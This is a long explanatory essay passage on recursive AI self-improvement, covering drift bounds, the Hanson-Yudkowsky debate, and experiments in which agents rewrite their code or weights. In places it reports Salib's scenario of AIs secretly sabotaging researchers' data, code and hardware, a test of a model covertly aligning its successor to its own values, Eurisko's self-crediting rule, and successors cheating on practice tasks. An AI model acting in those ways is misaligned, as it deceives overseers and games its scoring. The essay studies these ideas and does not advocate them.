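- *A wrong utility function.* Its score for each step may be off by up to ε.
- *Wrong beliefs.* Its probabilities for what it will observe next may be off by up to ε.
- *Impatience.* It uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, so it cares too little about later results.

Only poor choices let the loss grow over time. After t steps in which the agent may modify itself, the expected loss from that step onward can be as large as:

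min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss cannot exceed the second term, which is the highest total possible in the model. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the maximum of 10 at step 67.

The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, it values a result at step 67 at less than a thousandth of the same result now. Losing everything from step 67 onward therefore lowers the total value it calculates at step 1 by 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of that size may install a chain of versions that work perfectly for 66 steps and then do everything wrong. Tětek and colleagues constructed such a chain to show that their formula is close to exact.

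An agent with mistaken knowledge but perfect choices does not deteriorate in this way, because it never installs a version that is worse by its own estimate. With the same γ and ε, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10 from a wrong utility function and at most about 1.7 from wrong beliefs, however long it runs. A wrong discount factor can cause a large loss, even though that loss does not grow over time. If the correct factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it may give up a good result at every later step for about six good ones at the start, losing about 87 out of a possible 100. An agent with several imperfections can deteriorate exponentially if one of them is making poor choices.

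These are worst cases, in a model where the agent can make any rewrite at any time and people cannot correct it. The model also requires only the first version to come within ε of the best possible result, so its successors may be much worse. If a validation gate required every new version to meet the same standard, measured from the moment it took over, the expected loss would never exceed ε.

The exponential result is a good reason to worry about drift, but it gives the agent little reason to refuse. The agent estimates that the entire decline will reduce its discounted utility by at most ε. The people who will depend on it at step 67 have much more reason to object. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself, but they warn that in their model the agent's reasoning about this would contain the same errors.

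### Replies that narrow the argument

Some improvements hardly affect an agent's goals. If the firm's agent replaces its memory search with one that returns the same notes in half the time, its goals stay the same, and it may be able to prove that the results are identical. It could also move to faster computers or run extra copies of itself.

Salib answers that better hardware might require the agent to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that greater speed can itself change priorities, since a human mind running very fast would struggle to deal with the slow physical world. Copies might compete with one another, or behave as a group in ways that none of them intended, as companies do.

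The point about factories is weak, because an agent could rent faster computers. Copies are a more serious problem, but the agent might limit the risk by deleting each copy when it finishes its task. The argument is therefore convincing mainly for further training and redesign. This greatly limits the argument, because an agent that became a hundred times faster could use the extra time to learn how to make the riskier changes safely.

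Aligning an improved version of itself may also be easier for an agent than aligning AI is for people. A commenter on *truepath's shortform* suspects that aligning an extension of one's own abilities is much easier than aligning a completely new kind of mind. An agent can experiment on copies of itself and keep backups. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs might begin with a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust. But the agent would have to finish its checks before handing over control, because a successor with different goals would not want to restore the old version. Improving gradually also takes more steps, and each step could introduce an error.

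Salib accepts that his reason to refuse disappears if an agent can align its successor. But this ability would not make the agent safe for people, because the agent would pass on its own goals. An agent with one easily measured goal may also find it easier to check a successor than an agent with a subtle idea of human welfare would. In that case, caution would hold back the agents people would most like to see improve.

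*Agents don't have to be aligned to help us* argues that the same reasoning offers some hope. An agent that cannot trust its successor would rather compete only with people than with both people and the successor, so it has reason to help people delay the successor. If it can trust its successor, it has an alignment technique that people might be able to take from it.

A rival or a deadline can make it worthwhile for an agent to risk losing its goals. Suppose an agent expects a result worth 6 by its present goals if it stays as it is, 10 if it improves and keeps those goals, and 0 if it improves and loses them. It should improve only if it has more than a 60% chance of keeping them. If a rival is about to overtake it, so that staying as it is would be worth only 2, any chance above 20% is enough. If its developers are about to replace it with a system that won't pursue its goals, almost any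 chance is enough.

Salib thought AIs might avoid such races more easily than people, because there would be few of them at first and they might read one another's code. But in his argument, AIs refrain from improving themselves partly because they cannot interpret their own weights, and they probably could not interpret another AI's weights either. He also suggested that identical copies could predict each other's choices, but this would not help an AI predict a rival of a different design.

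Whether an agent in a race will refuse to improve itself depends largely on the kind of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, so reliable assurances may be enough to keep both from going ahead. The danger to the agent's goals exists in both games, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is not enough to stop the agent. Salib thinks AI development may be a stag hunt. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that people at a safety event in October 2026 disagreed about whether the decision to start recursive self-improvement is a prisoner's dilemma.

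### Replies that defeat its conclusion

Developers may improve an agent whether or not it wants them to. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that AI developers are trying to build technology that can improve itself, and Conitzer lists several new companies with the same aim. An agent's reluctance would matter only if it could refuse, or could do the work badly without anyone noticing. Salib imagined AIs corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware to stop them from building more capable systems. He thought this might save people from a disaster of their own making, but it would also mean that AIs were deceiving and overruling the people in charge of them.

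Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and it did both without objection. This is weak evidence against Salib, because the new model was far less capable than the AI that built it and posed no threat to it. Still, there is no sign of the predicted plateau, since Conitzer finds it very hard to name a task that researchers are confident AI will not soon be able to do. Salib had warned that people might push AI past the human level themselves. So even if an agent has every reason Salib describes to avoid improvement, that does not make improvement unlikely.

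Salib's argument also fails for an agent that does not care what its successor wants, a possibility the commenter on *truepath's shortform* raises. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues is one example. Another would be an agent that cares only about completing its assigned task, even if that task is to build its own replacement.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the models that learn from it, includes a test question about how a model would align its successor. The model can follow an official specification, though it may lose its own preferences, or secretly align the successor with its own values. A model that sincerely chose the specification would not refuse an improvement just to protect its own preferences. Developers have good reason to train models to make that choice.

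If each of a hundred agents independently refuses to improve itself with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 0.37. Once one goes ahead, the other ninety-nine have a more capable rival and less reason to hold back.

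## The view that access to source code changes little

Yudkowsky expected that a mind able to read its own code would find large improvements to make there. The economist Robin Hanson thought this was mostly the wrong place to look. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the argument they began on a shared blog in late 2008. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in ability by one AI.

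### Many small insights

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and sometimes a set of them improves quickly, but Hanson observed that such bursts usually run out. He counted no more than three in history large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

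The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

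In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson compares a mind to a city. Nobody deeply understands how New York is organised or why it works so well. Hanson does not expect anyone to find a brilliant theory of cities that might set off runaway growth, in which each improvement makes it more worthwhile to improve the other parts. He thinks a city works well mainly when people get many details right. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his similar view that having as much computing power as an insect is not enough, because people could not yet solve all the small, messy problems that an insect solves.

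Suppose the agent that looks after a small firm's computers makes a hundred mistakes a year. Ten come from its poor memory search and ninety from not knowing some detail, such as which printer jams on thick paper. A perfect search routine would prevent the first ten. The agent would have to learn ninety separate facts to prevent the rest, and its source code contains none of them.

Hanson also expected gains to spread. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture. Hanson asks how that team could out-invent the rest of the world, where better software also speeds up the invention of software. If the team kept its discoveries secret, it would slow its rivals but lose the income from selling the discoveries.

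Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this largely explained why human brains came to dominate the world and Engelbart's team did not. His reply also applies to the firm's agent, which might learn the ninety facts much sooner if it found a better way of learning. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest where even a very clever learner would gain knowledge slowly.

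*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, gives Hanson a slightly better record. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He also roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Progress instead took vast computing power, a large share of everything people have written, and many small refinements. But Hanson was wrong about Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, which he thought promising and Yudkowsky dismissed. In *Foom Update*, a post from 2022, Hanson accepted that recent systems suggested architecture had a substantial influence.

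Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in days without any human games and surpassed programs that had started by learning from them. Hanson answered that he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. Language models seem to support Hanson's view. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 950 million weights for every line of code, but that ratio does not settle how much content matters, because the weights hold methods of reasoning as well as facts.

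The evidence on sharing is also mixed. The review credits Hanson with predicting that AI designs would converge. Most leading models now use the same kind of network, the transformer, so an improvement to one can help many others. Some commenters objected that developers mostly train each model afresh, and that a language model can pass on little of what it has learned except by letting another model train on its outputs. Companies also keep their methods secret. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the AI company Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence behind a report on its progress because that evidence might help competitors.

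Hanson's position would be much harder to defend if an AI redesigned its own architecture and, with the same data and hardware, gained a lead across many kinds of work that nobody could close for a year. It is more plausible while the leading developers remain close in capability and progress through many small improvements.

### Why code looks easier to edit than a brain

Even if a better architecture would bring large gains, an AI might not be able to find it by reading its own code. The researcher Max Daniel suspected that people wrongly treat an advanced AI like a present-day program when they conclude that it will improve itself more easily than they can improve themselves. They may draw this conclusion because changing a line of code is much easier than operating on a brain.

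Daniel argued that, at the physical level, rearranging matter on a disk is not obviously easier than rearranging it in a brain. Programs are easy to edit because programmers have built layers of language between the circuits and their own thinking, from machine instructions up to languages such as Python. He suggested that they could build these layers only because programs have been much simpler than the programmers' minds. An AI that tried to revise itself would not have this advantage, because it would have to understand something as complicated as itself.

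The 1,686 lines of code that run V4-Pro form about 1.4 million pairs that might affect each other, while its 1.6 trillion weights form more than 10²⁴. Daniel agreed with a commenter that size does not matter in itself, but he thought larger systems might also be harder to understand.

The commenter expected AI to be closer to ordinary code than to a brain, because people choose its design and training objective. Daniel replied that someone can know a lot about how a mind developed without knowing how to change it. For example, psychologists know a lot about childhood and education but cannot make a specific change to an adult's brain.

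Daniel's argument is weaker against trial and error. An AI can copy itself, alter each copy in a different way and keep whichever does best, without understanding why that copy won. A person who wanted 80% more neurons in each cortical column would have to wait for decades of basic research, whereas an AI could begin the same experiment on a network at once, although it would have to pay for the training. Daniel accepted that AI would probably get results sooner than people do from education reform or genetic engineering, but added that some tests would remain slow because they depend on events in the outside world, such as whether a repair lasts a year.

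The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI will understand itself just because it is software, but much less reason to doubt that it can improve. The argument would be stronger if precise edits to weights turned out to cause more unwanted side effects as models grow. It would be much weaker if somebody built the equivalent of a programming language for weights. The firm's agent could then write "always ask before deleting a backup", and a tool would translate the sentence into changes that affected nothing else.

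### Introspective and extrospective self-improvement

Nobody has such a tool for the whole of a large model, and an AI can have access to all its weights without any special insight into them. In November 2025 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argued that people had therefore begun to use "recursive self-improvement" for something quite different from what Yudkowsky meant, which was an AI that understands and rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Companies that plan to automate AI research mostly have in mind systems that work as human researchers do, choosing training data, adjusting settings, improving practice tasks and checking whether test scores rise.

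Suppose an AI notices that its working memory is too small for research. In Yudkowsky's picture, it finds the part responsible and enlarges it. A present-day model might recognise the same weakness, but this would not tell it which weights to change. It would have to run experiments, much as it would on a model from another company. A commenter on Lermen's post called these two processes "introspective" and "extrospective" self-improvement. Lermen drew different conclusions about them:

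| | Introspective | Extrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very probably a fast takeoff, because the AI sees the effects of its changes quickly | Slower rounds of work, though AI development still speeds up substantially |
| Goals | Perhaps easier to preserve, because the AI probably understands how its preferences are stored | Each generation has to align the next, and the goals may drift |
| Human control | Eventually lost by default | Eventually lost by default |

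Lermen also thought extrospective improvement was more likely to go wrong. A new generation of models might learn to cheat on practice tasks designed by its less capable predecessors, and so earn high scores without gaining the intended skills.

The distinction alone is not enough to support the table's last row. Lermen's reason is that each generation of AI will still be better at AI research than the one before, so people would eventually fall behind. But that leads to a loss of control only if people fail to align the AIs and let them continue. The two processes may also differ in how much people can see. The commenter thought introspective improvement was more dangerous because a single system would both observe and change its own thinking, perhaps without leaving an outside record. Extrospective research produces code, experiments and training runs that people can inspect.

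Opacity may also be temporary. Lermen expected introspective improvement to arrive eventually, for example after automated researchers discovered designs that are easier to interpret. Commenters on the post warned that research meant to help people understand networks might also help networks edit themselves. They argued that current AI is better at simple, repetitive work than at large conceptual advances, so it would be well suited to going through millions of small circuits in its own network and adjusting each one, if the network were readable. Another reader doubted this would bring much, because progress currently comes from computing power, human research and experiments, not direct edits.

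Researchers can already measure how accurately models report on their own workings and how many of a model's neurons people can interpret. To test the opacity argument directly, they could give a model its own weights and give the same weights to an equally capable model of a different design. If the first model repeatedly found better changes, the argument would fail. If both found equally good changes, the first model would have no special insight into itself.

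### Fast research without self-understanding

Opacity would slow an AI down only if rapid progress required self-understanding. Christiano rejected that assumption in his 2022 reply to Soares and Bensinger. Improving AI is one of many kinds of work that people do, so he expected AI to surpass people at AI research around the time it surpassed them at other work. He roughly guessed even odds that AI would outperform people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it outperformed them at AI research.

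Christiano saw no sign of the special sense for code that Yudkowsky had described. AI had learned to program at about the same pace as it learned other things, using tools like the ones people use. He expected AI to take over some parts of the research while people still contributed to others, so progress would accelerate over years.

He also thought it a mistake to ask only whether each improvement makes more than one further improvement possible. Even weak systems can meet that condition, and the more important question is how long each round takes. If each round brings 10% more improvement than the last, the gain per round doubles after a little over seven rounds, which might take a week or most of a decade. Soares replied that he expected a sudden jump for reasons other than self-improvement. Natural selection had carried humans past some threshold that chimpanzees never crossed, and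 he thought AI might cross a similar one.

Christiano's claim about pace has held up less well than his claim about method. Salvaggio explains that developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which has brought especially large gains in coding and mathematics. Models' programming has moved ahead of some of their other skills because its answers are easy to check, not because of any insight the models have into themselves.

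Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* that the systems of 2022 had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". By May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing 80% of the code the company adopted. The independent evaluator METR has since estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the test scores of Anthropic's models rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, mostly because of AI help with code. None of this required Claude to understand its own weights. This is a serious problem for the argument that opaque AI must improve slowly, but not for the views of Lermen and Christiano, who both expected ordinary research to speed up.

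In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, still expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano's forecast was more gradual. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. He would be wrong if AI sped up its own development several times over while remaining of little use elsewhere.

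### What the "self" is

The writer Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every automated improvement loop depends on a signal that replaces a person's judgement about which changes are good. Something has to produce that signal, and something has to revise it when it stops working. Salvaggio argues that a present-day model cannot produce equally good signals for every layer of its own design. On this view, the "self" that improves is a larger system that includes the model, its tests and the people who choose them.

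Salvaggio compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Teams of agents usually consist of copies with the same training, so without new input they tend to converge on the same ideas. He cites a summer 2026 experiment in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

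This is good evidence that the agents lacked judgement about what to try, which is the first step in an improvement loop. But it is weaker evidence about a company where researchers supply that judgement and AI does much of the remaining work. The company and its models can improve quickly together, whether or not anyone calls them a "self". Salvaggio's question matters more for control, because the boundary of the "self" moves whenever people hand another decision to an AI, as when an engineer starts to accept an agent's own test results.

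Salvaggio's doubts would weaken if agents kept finding varied and useful ideas over many rounds without human direction, and noticed when their own tests stopped measuring what mattered. The doubts would strengthen if more capable agents still became repetitive whenever people stopped choosing the questions.

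## How much present systems can read and change in themselves

Programs that rewrite themselves have existed for more than forty years. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built one called Eurisko, which he described in *EURISKO* (1983). It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Eurisko stored these rules in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so a rule could examine and change another rule or itself.

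### What Eurisko did with access to its own rules

Eurisko gave each rule a number for its worth, and raised the number when the rule helped to discover something valuable. One rule that the program had written soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it only watched for valuable new discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards, Lenat blocked them from changing a small part of it. Another new rule rated all machine-written rules as bad and called for their removal, but it was one of the first rules that Eurisko deleted.

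Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for the war game Traveller, and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. He ran the program at night and sorted through its results in the morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) why such progress fades. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had found mathematical ideas by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Lisp is so close to mathematical notation that many of these changes produced another meaningful idea, but as the programs grew longer, small changes mostly produced nonsense. For Eurisko, Lenat invented a notation in which small changes to a rule more often produced a meaningful one. Eurisko could edit whatever he wrote in this notation, but a person had to work out why Lisp had stopped working. Lenat came to think that programs first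 needed far more general knowledge, and he turned to Cyc, the database that Hanson thought promising.

### Agents that rewrite their scaffold

Language models revived the idea, because the changes they propose to a program usually make sense. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short "improver", a program that asks a language model for better versions of some other program, scores them and returns the best. They then gave the improver its own text to improve:

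I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û measures how well an improver does, on average, at improving solutions to a set of tasks.

GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use known search methods, such as genetic algorithms. One rewritten improver, developed on a single puzzle, also did better than the original on five new tasks. It scored 75.1% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original, but gained only 1.5 points on another task. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, successive rewrites made the improver worse.

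The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a complete programming agent. It drops Schmidhuber's demand for a proof and tests each rewrite instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with an agent that ran on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Their system then produced 80 new agents by repeating these steps:

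1. *Choose a parent.* The system keeps an archive of earlier agents and draws one at random, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. *Diagnose a weakness.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It then writes up one general improvement as a request to a programmer.
3. *Rewrite.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
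4. *Test.* The child tries 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python programs. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it solves over 40% and ranks among the top two agents, it tries another 140.
5. *Keep or discard.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to this weight:

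w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solved 30% but has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This lets it return to versions it has rarely built on, whose changes may prove useful later.

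The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The best human-designed open-source agent scored 51% on the same 200 tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The machine made the kind of changes a competent engineer might make. For example, it learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

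Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | Best SWE-bench score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always branches from the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% |

An agent that never changed could thus raise the score by 19 points by rewriting others, and the run with self-modification gained 11 more. Self-modification may not account for all 11, because the run without it cost less than half as much. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change, which is better evidence that the agents became more skilled at rewriting. But almost half of the full system's rewrites produced an agent that could not edit code, even though the agent making the change could read every line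 of the code.

The gains partly depended on the model. On the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. The best Polyglot agent had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, and it beat the original by little more than one point on each of two Claude models. Its changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

### Letting the agent choose what to improve

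In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 decided what to improve and the agent only made the change. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, left both jobs to the agent. In their system, SICA, the highest-scoring version so far reads the record of earlier versions, picks an improvement and makes it. Test results count for half of the score, and cost and speed count for a quarter each.

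SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in a run that cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, with the ninth version scoring 47%, the thirteenth 27% and the fourteenth 53%. Much of the early gain came from editing files faster, which mattered because the agent had only five minutes per task. On mathematics and science questions that o3-mini already answered well by itself, SICA found little to improve. Robeyns and colleagues also struggled to get it to propose new and worthwhile changes, because its first ideas strongly influenced the later ones.

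SICA could edit its whole codebase, but it was a programming agent tested on programming. An agent that gets better at programming probably also gets better at rewriting its own code, but this may not be true of one that gets better at judging research papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to other kinds of work. It combined the part that does the task and the part that rewrites the agent in one program, and let the system edit all of it. The rewriting part's only initial instruction was to modify any part of the code.

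The system added a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had helped, without being told to. It learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, scoring 0.71 on new papers. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on this task, and a version that people had adapted for the task scored 0.59, though the difference between 0.71 and 0.59 could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting part had improved. They moved it to an unfamiliar task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped it from changing further. Within 50 rounds it produced an agent that scored 0.62, while the rewriting part from the start of the experiment typically produced nothing that scored above 0. This is good evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement. The size of the gain means less, because the first agent scored 0 simply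 for giving its answers in the wrong format. When both versions of the rewriting part could keep changing for 200 rounds, the old one reached 0.61 and the new one 0.64, which is not a significant difference.

Later work has mostly started from stronger models, so a better scaffold adds less. A survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), lists three systems that began at around 70% on SWE-bench and gained between 1.4 and 9.4 points by changing their tools, their memory or the material they read. Other researchers have replaced the loop's rule for choosing parents with another human-designed rule. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent together with all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may lead to excellent ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this system scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench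 tasks, though with a different model.

People also influence the result through the agent's standing instructions. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 5 worked to improve a problem-solving program over 15 sessions. This program was separate from the one the agent ran on, and the model, scoring and instructions stayed fixed. The agent chose each change, tested it and decided whether to keep it, making all four decisions in the loop without human review. On a geometry problem from a programming contest, all ten agents given a few lines of instructions favouring openness to change did better than all ten given instructions favouring conservation.

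### Models that write their own training data

None of these systems changed the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model influence its weights indirectly through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a set of statements that follow from the passage, which may also include training settings. An ordinary training procedure then adjusts the weights to fit those statements. In the outer loop, the adjusted model answers questions without seeing the passage, and the researchers train the original model to write more of the self-edits that led to good answers.

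Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, and training on SEAL's self-edits gave 47.0%, slightly more than training on material written by the larger GPT-4.1. On visual puzzles, where a small model chose its own training settings, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it practised writing them. Settings chosen by people still did better. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

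SEAL changes its weights without reading them. Zweiger and colleagues note that showing the model its own weights would be infeasible, so it sees only the passage. It learns by trial and error which kinds of notes work, without knowing how they change its weights.

According to *STABLE* (2025), SEAL's successive self-edits can also overwrite what the model learned earlier, because SEAL has no check against this. *STABLE* adds a validation gate that rejects or weakens any edit that causes too much forgetting. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) instead trains a model to choose which of its layers to update, with a reward that counts both what it learns and what it forgets.

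*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in another system that updates its weights repeatedly. After five further updates, the model retained 19.3% of its recall of the first set of facts. When half of the material in each update came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8%, but it learned less of the new material, and someone had to keep all the old material.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) gives the model more freedom in how it writes self-edits, but a fixed training procedure still updates the weights, as in SEAL.

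### Models that edit their weights directly

In November 2026, two groups removed the training procedure and let a model calculate its own new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and its marked answers to mathematics problems. The model could write Python code to inspect and change the weights. It could also run itself up to twenty times per session to test an edit or record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

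The researchers supplied a tool for one particular kind of edit:

W_new = W − α u uᵀ W

W is a table of weights, u is a direction in the hidden state (a pattern across its numbers) and α is a fraction. The edit reduces W's contribution to that pattern by the fraction α. For example, if the pattern is just the first number in the hidden state, the edit shrinks the first row of W by that fraction.

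In five of eight sessions, the model tested its edits and then withdrew them. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and another edit also produced a significant gain. The model often failed by repeating itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edits made such failures less common, so they may have let the model use mathematical ability it already had, without adding any. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another.

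Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model withdrew all of its edits, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This suggests that a careless edit is more likely to ruin a model than to improve it, so the larger model's success was probably not pure luck.

Fan and colleagues also had the undamaged model repair a copy of itself that could solve almost nothing after they replaced eight rows of its weights with random numbers. The model found and repaired the damage without seeing the original values. The copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, though the model had used only text problems to make the repair. This is impressive engineering, but it required little insight into how the model works, because the random numbers were typically 200 times as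 large as normal weights and a simple comparison of row sizes would have revealed them.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let a model's edits to itself accumulate over five generations. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights wrote eight candidate edits in each generation. Their system tested these on 500 problems that the model could not see and made the best one permanent if it helped. The edited model then wrote the next eight.

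Accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations and none in the fifth. Some of this may be luck, because the best of eight useless edits will often appear to help a little. A separate set of 500 problems, which played no part in choosing the edits, is a fairer test. Accuracy there rose by 1.45 points, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

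In this experiment, the model typically compares hidden states from right and wrong answers and weakens the difference between them. Zhang and Li suggested this method in the model's instructions, so the model did not have to discover it. The method also does not require a model to work on itself. Fan and colleagues mention earlier work in which a leading model edited the weights of a much smaller one. The experiment is therefore an example of extrospective self-improvement, in which a model studies its own network as it would any other.

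### Which decisions the systems made

The systems differ less in what they could edit than in how much of the improvement loop they controlled.

| System | What it could change | Decisions it made | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | Proposed changes, tested them and selected one | The model, the tasks and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Wrote the changes, after o1 had chosen what to improve | The models, the tests, the archive and the choice of parents |
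| SICA | The agent's code | Proposed changes | The model, the scoring formula and the rule that the best version edits next |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that rewrites it | Proposed changes | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| SEAL | Its training data and some settings | Proposed changes | The training procedure, the questions and the reward |
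| Zhang and Li's model | Its weights, within set limits | Proposed changes | The hidden test, the acceptance rule and the limits on each edit |
| Fan and colleagues' model | Most of its weights | Proposed edits, tested them, selected one and decided whether to submit it | The problems, the marking and a few protected layers |

In every case, people decided what counted as a correct answer or a good score. The model that edited its own weights in Fan and colleagues' experiment had the most influence, but the researchers still ran a final test on problems it could not see before it decided whether to submit an edit.

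### What models know about their own workings

A model that could observe its own thinking might need fewer experiments. Jack Lindsey tested for this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces inside a model. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

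Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the best strength and in the best layer. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. It failed to detect weak patterns, and very strong ones made it incoherent. In another test, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it.

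These results suggest that a model has some access to its internal states and does not merely infer them from the text of the conversation. But this access is unreliable and involves temporary states, not the weights that produce them. Detecting that the idea of capital letters is present does not reveal which weights produced it or how to change them.

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami, Jain and Sinha repeated the main experiment on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also named the concept about 20% of the time. It did badly when they varied the question slightly, for example by making it multiple choice. It was much better at judging the strength of an injected pattern, picking the correct level out of four up to 70% of the time. A model may therefore be able to detect a disturbance in itself without being able to identify it.

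*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, tested self-knowledge in language models. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that the examples did not contain. This advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

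### Whether weights could become readable

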